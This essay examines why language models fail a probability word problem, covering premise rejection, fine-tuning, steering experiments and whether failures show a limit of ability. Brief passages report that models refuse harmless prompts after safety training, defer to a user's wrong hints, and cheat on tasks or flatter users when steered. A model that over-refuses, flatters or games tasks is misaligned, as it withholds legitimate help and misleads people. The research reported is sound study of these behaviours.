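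So models sometimes reject a faulty premise even when the problem has no moral content. If the contradiction between "well-behaved" and "bad" causes the rejections in "The Dogs of Alice", deleting the remark about good behaviour should make those rejections rare. The model should also reject an equally contradictory problem without a moral word, such as one that describes four silent dogs and asks whether Hercules is noisy. If the model objects to "bad" but not to "noisy", the moral word is the more likely cause.

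### Training for approval or harmlessness

Developers first train a model to predict text, which they call *pretraining*. They then *fine-tune* it to follow instructions, give answers that people like and refuse harmful requests. If people preferred kind answers during this stage, the model may have learned to avoid unkind ones. In the dog problem, such a model could dispute the premise, refuse to answer or choose the option that adds a compliment.

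#### Instruction tuning

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak et al., 2024) found that models often showed stronger cognitive biases after being trained to follow instructions. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) makes this finding harder to interpret. It measured belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, on a scale from −1 to 1. On one version of the test, fine-tuning raised the T5 model's score from −0.03 to 0.50 but lowered OLMo's from 0.04 to −0.32.

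The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the other's instruction data and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Pretraining therefore seems to matter more, at least for these two fairly small models. But learning to follow instructions differs from learning to please people or avoid harm, and the study didn't test moral labels in probability problems.

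#### Safety training

Safety training can make models refuse harmless requests. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) compares a model before and after such training, using strings of random tokens as prompts. After training, the model was more likely to begin its responses with words typical of a refusal, although the prompts contained nothing to refuse. This general tendency should affect "bad" and "deaf" equally, so it can't explain a gap between them.

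A prompt's format can also affect a model's caution. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) tests models for social stereotypes in several formats. In a decision task, the models refused 16.1% of prompts on average, but when they answered, they chose the stereotyped option 98% of the time. In a format that compared two sentences and looked more like a test for bias, they chose it only 54% of the time and added a warning to 39.4% of responses. "A bad dog" is much milder than a discriminatory statement and may not trigger any of this caution.

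Safety training doesn't have to make a model worse at mathematics. *SafeMath* (Basu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of 1,900 arithmetic problems with harmful or sensitive content, and a training method that reduced harmful output while mathematical performance stayed the same or improved.

#### Misleading hints

If a model tends to give answers that win approval, it should also tend to agree with the user. Avena and colleagues tested this by adding a wrong answer to their probability problems, presented as the user's opinion. The table shows how far accuracy fell on average, relative to each model's usual level, and what that drop would mean for a model that normally scores 0.59.

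| The user's hint | Average loss | Score falls from 0.59 to |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer alone | 11% | 0.53 |
| A wrong answer with a faulty argument that the researchers wrote | 7% | 0.55 |
| A wrong answer with a faulty argument that another model had produced | 34% | 0.39 |

Every configuration lost accuracy, and reasoning mode did not clearly help. A tendency to agree with the user can't fully explain the losses, because they differed greatly across the three tests even though the user expressed an opinion in all of them. The researchers suggest that models are swayed by each other's arguments because those arguments resemble correct ones.

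The choice of wrong answers may also have mattered. In the first two tests, the researchers chose answers that tempt people, while in the third they chose answers that had misled a model, usually one of the better ones, and so may have been likely to mislead other models too. A fairer comparison would use the same wrong answer in all three tests. It would also present the same hint once as the user's opinion and once as an anonymous note, since a model that tends to tell users what they want to hear should follow the hint more often when it is the user's opinion.

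None of these hints involved a moral judgement. To test for approval-seeking in the dog problem, a tester could make Hercules the user's own dog in one version and a stranger's in another. If the model avoids "bad" because the word could hurt the user's feelings, the gap between "bad" and "deaf" should be larger for the user's dog.

A tester could check the effect of fine-tuning by running the same problem on a model before and after it. If the gap between answers to the different wordings is just as large before fine-tuning, fine-tuning didn't create it. Shaw and colleagues made a similar comparison with moral dilemmas and found that fine-tuned versions of two small models were more sensitive to irrelevant stories, but the pattern didn't hold for every family of models.

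### Moral or emotional content inside the model

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, which every layer updates. Components called *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens. The word "bad" or an emotional tone changes these numbers, which could interfere with the calculation that follows.

#### Are there moral components?

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examines 14 models whose internal workings are open to researchers, using pairs of phrases such as "comforting a crying child" and "mocking a crying child". The researchers had already found ten attention heads in each model that strongly affected moral verdicts. They copied the output of one attention head from one phrase to the other and measured how much the model's verdict changed.

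They then tested these heads on pairs about manners, prudence, taste and evidence. When the prompt ended in "morally", the heads made the same proportional contribution for moral pairs as for the others (a ratio of 1.00). Without that word, the ratio was 0.90. Heads that appear specific to morality therefore seem to handle many kinds of judgement. Without "morally", they were also just as important for phrases in which something good or bad simply happened to a person.

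The researchers also looked for *features*, which are patterns in the hidden state that separate moral from neutral prompts. In one small Llama model, these features mostly responded to the word "morally":

| Prompt | Average activity of the features |
|---|---|
| Moral phrase ending in "morally" | 0.150 |
| The same phrase ending in "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral phrase with its usual ending | 0.001 |
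| Neutral phrase ending in "morally" | 0.096 |

If the same components process moral and non-moral criticism, an unflattering word such as "ugly" or a word for a misfortune such as "deaf" might affect answers to the dog problem as much as "bad" does. However, the study measured verdicts such as "justified" and "wrong", not answers to probability problems.

#### Emotion and irrelevant stories

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and the researchers averaged its internal activity to find a direction for each emotion. To test whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the model's hidden state, a technique called *steering*, while it chose between activities. Steering towards "blissful" raised an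 activity's rating by 212 points on a scale like the one used in chess, while steering towards "hostile" lowered it by 303. The directions also influenced how often the model cheated on tasks or flattered users.

Cue words can mislead research on emotion as well as morality. *Do LLMs “Feel”?* addresses this by using input texts without emotion words, so that differences inside the model must come from the emotion it is expressing.

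Shaw and colleagues found that irrelevant stories with emotional content can change models' moral judgements. In difficult dilemmas, the stories raised or lowered the probability of choosing an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average. Pictures of garbage or beautiful scenery, for example, had a similar but generally weaker effect, so words shared by the story and the dilemma can't be the only cause. GPT-4.1 was less sensitive than the small models. Telling models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably reduce the effect, and neither did reasoning in the one small model where the researchers tested it.

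That model's written reasoning suggests a different explanation. After reading about an untidy roommate, it wrote that the user might be in a bad mood and discussed what such a person would probably do. It used the story as evidence about the user, which is closer to reading the prompt as conversation than to having its processing disrupted. Shaw and colleagues say they can't explain the effect with confidence.

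#### Why a representation doesn't prove an effect on arithmetic

A model may represent that a dog is bad without using that information when it compares probabilities. Similarly, a spreadsheet can show negative totals in red. The colour is closely related to the total, but repainting the cell doesn't change the sum.

In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number of milligrams in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the activity of the emotion directions changed with the dose. The number affected the model's representation of emotion, but this doesn't show that emotion affects how the model handles numbers.

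Dokme and colleagues found that emotional rewriting moves hidden states three to four times as far as neutral paraphrasing. But a larger change isn't necessarily harmful, and they don't establish which layers or heads might cause the errors.

Steering gives stronger evidence of a cause, but it can damage a model in ways that ordinary text would not. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy produced fluent, cheerful text, while steering towards anger produced incoherent text full of garbled profanity. A model in that state would probably fail at arithmetic, but that failure wouldn't show that a word problem with angry wording has the same effect.

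Researchers already have methods that could test arithmetic directly. *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents* (2026) describes a way to change emotional features inside a model and measure its performance on a task while the prompt stays the same. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) uses steering to study rational choice and varies its strength. For the dog problem, the test could go like this:

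1. Find a model with accessible hidden states that reliably fails the "bad" version more often than the "deaf" version.
2. Use unrelated text to find the direction that separates good things from bad ones.
3. Run the "bad" version, but replace its value along that direction with the value from the "deaf" version. If the evaluation causes the errors, there should be fewer of them.
4. Make the opposite replacement in the "deaf" version, which should cause more errors.
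5. Repeat both steps with changes of the same size in a random direction, which should have little effect.

The tester should also ask the model which trait the question mentions. If the model no longer answers "bad" after the replacement, it is solving a different problem.

### Choosing a test

For most of these explanations, a tester should apply each change to both versions and check whether the gap between their error rates shrinks. Suppose a model gets the "bad" version wrong 40% of the time and the "deaf" version wrong 25% of the time. After the tester makes the shorter option more explicit, the error rates fall to 20% and 5%. The original wording of that option was causing many errors, but the gap is still 15 points, so that wording doesn't explain the effect of the moral word.

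Measuring a change in the gap as precisely as the gap itself takes about four times as many runs in total, because there are four versions instead of two and each needs about twice as many runs. The gap may also have more than one cause, in which case addressing one of them might reduce the gap without removing it.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of a familiar problem | Move both versions into a story unlike any famous puzzle | The gap stays the same |
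| Association between words | Remove everything that suggests "well-groomed" from the description | The gap stays the same |
| "Bad" read as "bad and unkempt" | Vary the stated share of bad dogs that are well groomed | The model's choice doesn't change at about one half |
| A disputed premise | Delete the remark that the dogs are well-behaved | The model rejects the "bad" version just as often |
| Training for approval | Make Hercules the user's dog, then a stranger's | The gap is the same for both owners |
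| Training for harmlessness | Test the model before and after fine-tuning | The gap is just as large before fine-tuning |
| A change in internal processing | Exchange the good-or-bad signal between the two versions | Error rates don't change, or a random exchange changes them as much |

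## Judging whether a failed problem shows a limit of ability

When a model fails the dog problem, it is tempting to conclude that it can't reason about probability. But a wrong answer is compatible with three very different claims:

- *Inability*: the model can't apply the conjunction rule to a worded problem, however the writer phrases it.
- *Unreliability*: the model can apply the rule, but doesn't do so in every run or every wording.
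- *Faulty question*: the question is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong, so the "failure" is no evidence against the model.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The errors continue in neutral versions, in new wordings and with more reasoning | Steady success on an unfamiliar version |
| Unreliability | The model solves some runs or wordings and fails others | Nearly the same result in every wording |
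| Faulty question | Careful solvers dispute the key, or the errors stop after a repair | Independent solvers agree on both the reading and the answer |

### How often the question is at fault

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked physicists to find the causes of 308 apparent model errors on six physics benchmarks. The question or its answer key was at fault in 194 cases, and the grading was at fault in another 95. Only 19, or 6%, were mistakes by the model. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key had √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

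The model would probably be at fault for a larger share of the failures in an ordinary sample of wrong answers. For four of the benchmarks, the physicists examined only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed in every attempt, and a good model fails every time when the answer key is wrong.

In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations. They similarly marked several of its answers wrong at first, but the experts who had contributed those problems then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra was right in all of these cases, which raised its score to 49 out of 50 in a single run. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions, also had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers.

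Short probability problems are easier to check, but their answer keys can also be doubtful. In "The Bounded Envelope Game Show", from Avena and colleagues' counterintuitive set, the maximum prize is a random amount from 10 to 25 million. The host draws "a random integer" between 0 and that maximum, puts that amount in one envelope, and puts half of it in the other. Alice opens one at random and finds 8 million. The solver has to find her expected winnings if she switches.

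The other envelope contains 4 million if the host drew 8 million, and 16 million if he drew 16 million. He could have drawn 8 million under any maximum, but 16 million only under a maximum at least that large. If both draws can produce any whole amount, the two cases have weights of ln(25/10) ≈ 0.916 and ln(25/16) ≈ 0.446, and the expected value is

(4 × 0.916 + 16 × 0.446) / (0.916 + 0.446) ≈ 7.93 million

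The answer key gives 8.06 million for switching, slightly better than keeping the 8 million, but this is correct only if both draws produce whole millions. Read literally, the problem gives 7.93 million, which makes switching slightly worse. A model that answered 7.93 million would have solved the problem as written.

However, doubtful answer keys can't fully explain the low scores on this set. Each of the 20 problems can change the mean by at most 0.05. Even if every model had scored zero on the dog, greenhouse and envelope problems and deserved full marks on all three, the mean would rise only from 0.59 to 0.74, still far below the 0.96 on textbook exercises.

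### Right once or right every time

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently models answer easy questions. They started with questions that models had failed, each grouped with its variants, and kept the 251 groups whose main question most people could solve. They then discarded 115 of these groups because of ambiguity, errors in the answer key, grading trouble or variants that changed the task. Another AI model reviewed the remaining wrong answers and found that only 3% might be defensible. Wrong answers on a benchmark can therefore be treated as real failures, but only after the questions and grading have been checked thoroughly.

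The final benchmark has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in a group test the same skill with different names, details or pictures. Kelly and colleagues ran each question six times on 18 models, and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each question in a group four times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but got all 16 answers right in only 86% of groups on average. They got at least one of the 16 right in every group.

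Some of this drop is unavoidable, because many chances to fail add up. But the size of the drop gives a clue about the errors. Take a model that is right 97% of the time:

- If its errors were random slips, it would get all 16 answers right in 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of groups.
- If it always solved 97% of the questions and always failed the rest, with the failures scattered at random among the groups, the figure would be 0.97⁴, or about 89%.

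The observed 86% is much closer to the second figure, so the best models' errors seem to come mostly from particular questions they fail repeatedly. Asking such a question five more times won't help much, but rewording it might. Among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the groups with any error had errors in only one of their four questions. In one spatial problem, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. Of the 108 answers to that version, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of the 324 answers to the other three versions.

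These results fit unreliability better than inability, but they don't give an error rate for the dog problem. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had failed, so errors are more common than on ordinary questions. About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. The researchers had planned a category for probabilistic reasoning, but none of its questions passed the checks.

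#### GPT-5 and the 2020 election

Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) tested the conjunction rule directly in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*. They also tested the corresponding rule that the probability of "A or B" is never less than the probability of A. A judgement that breaks this rule is a *disjunction fallacy*.

The researchers repeated a study from shortly before the 2020 presidential election, in which Americans estimated how likely Joe Biden and Donald Trump were to win certain states. Some questions were about one state and others combined two. GPT-5 answered 78 questions for each of 553 participants, playing a person of the same age, gender, education and home state.

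| | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| "And" judgements that broke the rule | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" judgements that broke the rule | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Share of "and" errors where the estimate was higher than for *either* event alone | 37.0% | 0.5% |

GPT-5 was also almost perfectly consistent when it estimated Biden's and Trump's chances in the same state, which should add up to 100%. People missed that total by about 25 points on average.

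The conditions probably made GPT-5 less consistent. The instructions asked for intuitive first impressions, and GPT-5 could see only its seven most recent answers. When it estimated the chance that Trump would win both Ohio and Missouri, it often couldn't see its estimate for Ohio. A candidate strong enough to win Ohio would almost certainly win Missouri too, so even a tiny discrepancy could produce a conjunction fallacy. GPT-5 would commit one if it gave 68% for Ohio and later 69% for both states. Slips of this size would rarely push the estimate for both states above the one for Missouri as well, which could explain why it almost never exceeded both single-state estimates.

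Imannezhad and colleagues ran a control about the 2028 election, with "the Democratic candidate" and "the Republican candidate" instead of Biden and Trump. The error rates fell to 12.9% on "and" problems and 14.7% on "or" problems. Names that arouse strong feelings might increase errors, but the control also moved the election into the future and used only 100 of the profiles, so it can't isolate the effect of the names.

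GPT-5 followed the conjunction rule in more than four fifths of its judgements, so inability is a poor explanation for its errors. But it still broke the rule in almost one judgement in five, so it isn't reliable under these conditions.

### Steps for diagnosing a failure

A tester who finds a wrong answer can work through five steps.

1. **Check the key.** Two people should solve the problem without seeing the key and write down any other sensible reading. They should then read the model's argument as though it might be right. If it is defensible, the question needs a repair before the remaining steps are worth taking.
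2. **Test the matched neutral version.** If the model fails this too, the moral word isn't needed to explain the failure. If it succeeds consistently, inability becomes unlikely.
3. **Allow more reasoning.** Many models have a setting for how much they reason. On the mathematical and symbolic tasks in *Humanity's First Exam*, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 answers right in 97.5% of groups at high effort but only 55.1% at low effort. Avena and colleagues ran their reasoning models at medium effort, so some of their errors might disappear at a higher setting.
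4. **Sample repeatedly.** An occasional slip and a steady error need different remedies. If a model is right in 80% of independent runs, taking the majority answer from three runs raises its accuracy to about 90%. If it is right in only 20%, the same method lowers its accuracy to about 10%.
5. **Try several wordings.** Failure in all of them supports inability, while failure in one or two suggests that something in those wordings causes the trouble.

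Steps 2, 3 and 5 also need repeated runs.

### Three invented results for "The Dogs of Alice"

Suppose a tester applies these steps to three models. The table shows how many answers match the key. The repairs are those described earlier, including deleting the remark about good behaviour.

| Version | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published problem | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
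| Repaired, "bad" | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Repaired, "deaf" | 4 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Repaired, "bad", more reasoning | 6 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Five other wordings with "bad" | 22 of 100 | 81 of 100 | 99 of 100 |

Model X fails on every version of the problem. On the repaired "bad" version, guessing would produce a score as low as X's (five or fewer correct answers) only about 2% of the time, so X seems to choose the wrong option systematically. The moral word isn't the cause, because X does just as badly with "deaf". These results are good evidence that X can't solve this type of problem.

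X's wrong answers don't show that it lacks the mathematics altogether. The tester could state that 50 dogs in 1,000 are bad and that 40 are both bad and well groomed, then ask the question again. If X now answers correctly, it can compare the two probabilities but doesn't account for one group containing the other without the counts.

Model Y is unreliable. It nearly always solves the "deaf" version but solves the "bad" version less than half the time, a difference that would occur by chance in about one in a thousand tests. The gap almost disappears when the model reasons more. Out of 20 attempts at each of the five other wordings, it gets 20, 19, 20, 18 and 4 right.

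The word "bad" can't cause the failures by itself, since four other wordings contain it and produce hardly any. It may cause them only in combination with something else in the problem. To find out, the tester should replace "bad" with "deaf" in the wording where Y scored 4. If Y scores about 4 again, the other words in that version are responsible.

Model Z has the lowest score on the published problem but makes almost no mistakes after the repair. The tester finds that 15 of its 17 rejected answers are based on the reasoning that well-behaved dogs can't be bad, so both options are equally likely. The other two are premise rejections. The question was at fault, and Z's answers may follow its wording more closely than the answer key does.

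X and Z score 20% and 15% on the published problem alone. A benchmark would rate them about equally, although one has a serious weakness and the other has none that this problem can reveal.

### Are the models "genuine" reasoners?

Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners". But they also write that their evidence doesn't show a lack of mathematical capabilities, and that the models' abilities are not yet fully stable when the wording changes or the user suggests a wrong answer. Of the three claims above, they are making the one about unreliability, although the word "genuine" suggests inability.

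Critics who doubt that a failed problem shows a limit of ability rely on the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between *competence*, an underlying capacity, and *performance*, how somebody uses it on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the example of a student who knows the material but fails an exam because of anxiety. A student who cheats, on the other hand, can pass without knowing the material. The paper argues that researchers readily question whether a model's successes show competence but seldom ask whether its failures are misleading too.

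*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) adds that a failure rarely rules out an ability if something else explains the failure better. For instance, models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry" partly because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. On this view, Model Y's 19 correct answers about a deaf dog show that it has the ability, and its errors about a bad dog need some other explanation.

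The opposing side replies that an ability that disappears after a harmless rewording isn't very useful. *Line Goes Up?* (2025) argues that tests with deliberately altered problems provide strong evidence against robust competence in many language and reasoning tasks. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring success across a whole family of problems. Even strong models failed it on simple ordering tasks, though they did reasonably well up to a certain level of complexity. A higher score may therefore mean only that a model can solve a wider range of problems, not that it has mastered the task.

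If every success proves an ability and every failure is attributed to performance, no result could show that a model lacks the ability. The critics' view becomes testable when it makes a prediction, such as that more reasoning or a reminder of the conjunction rule will remove the errors. Success is evidence of ability only if luck and memory don't explain it. Luck is easy to rule out, since a model guessing between two answers would get at least 19 out of 20 right about once in 50,000 tests. Memory is harder to rule out because a neutral problem about a dog still resembles the Linda problem, so the tester should use several unfamiliar stories.

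Requiring success in every wording has the opposite weakness, which is that people would fail it. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students got the Linda problem wrong, but few psychologists would say that those students couldn't reason about probability at all. In Kelly and colleagues' study, people working without a calculator correctly answered about 91% of the main questions in the final set. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against holding models to standards that humans wouldn't meet.

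How much unreliability matters depends on the use. A model that solves 98% of problems has only about a 67% chance of getting 20 in a row right, if its errors are independent. That may be fine for a teacher who checks each solution, but not for a program that acts on the answers automatically. In both cases, Model Y's average score across the five other wordings (81%) and its lowest score (20%) are more useful than a judgment about whether it is a "genuine" reasoner.

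On the published evidence, the critics are right that Avena and colleagues haven't shown that the models can't reason about probability. The best score on the counterintuitive problems was 0.84, which would be very hard to reach without some ability to do so. But Avena and colleagues are right that high scores on textbook exercises didn't carry over to problems with misleading wording, and that matters to anyone who relies on these models.

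### Stronger models and famous theorems

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Google's Gemini 4 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 are newer and more capable than the models in that study. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about the equations of fluid flow, as one of them, and Kelly and colleagues cite a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

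These achievements make it less plausible that a leading model can't understand that some bad dogs are not well groomed. But its errors still matter, because the ability to prove theorems doesn't help a user who gets the wrong answer to a short problem.

Success in research doesn't guarantee that a model will get short problems right, partly because research allows many attempts. Suppose a system finds a valid proof in one attempt out of a thousand. In 5,000 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of finding a valid one, and a proof-checking program can discard the invalid ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about Hercules usually gets one answer and has no program to check it.

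A model must also work out what a worded problem is asking, and even strong models can still get this wrong. In one of the physics problems Ansari and colleagues examined, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found the numbers 48, 16 and 128 in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, but each time the model added their reciprocals instead. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) also reports that stronger models usually apply the right physics, but sometimes give a familiar textbook result or calculate a different quantity from the one requested.

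In *Humanity's First Exam*, the newest and largest models were generally the most consistent, so it would also be wrong to expect advanced models to be bad at easy problems. GPT-6.2 Astra got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of groups, compared with 25.6% for the much smaller GPT-6 Luna. On the mathematical and symbolic groups, Astra reached 98.3%.
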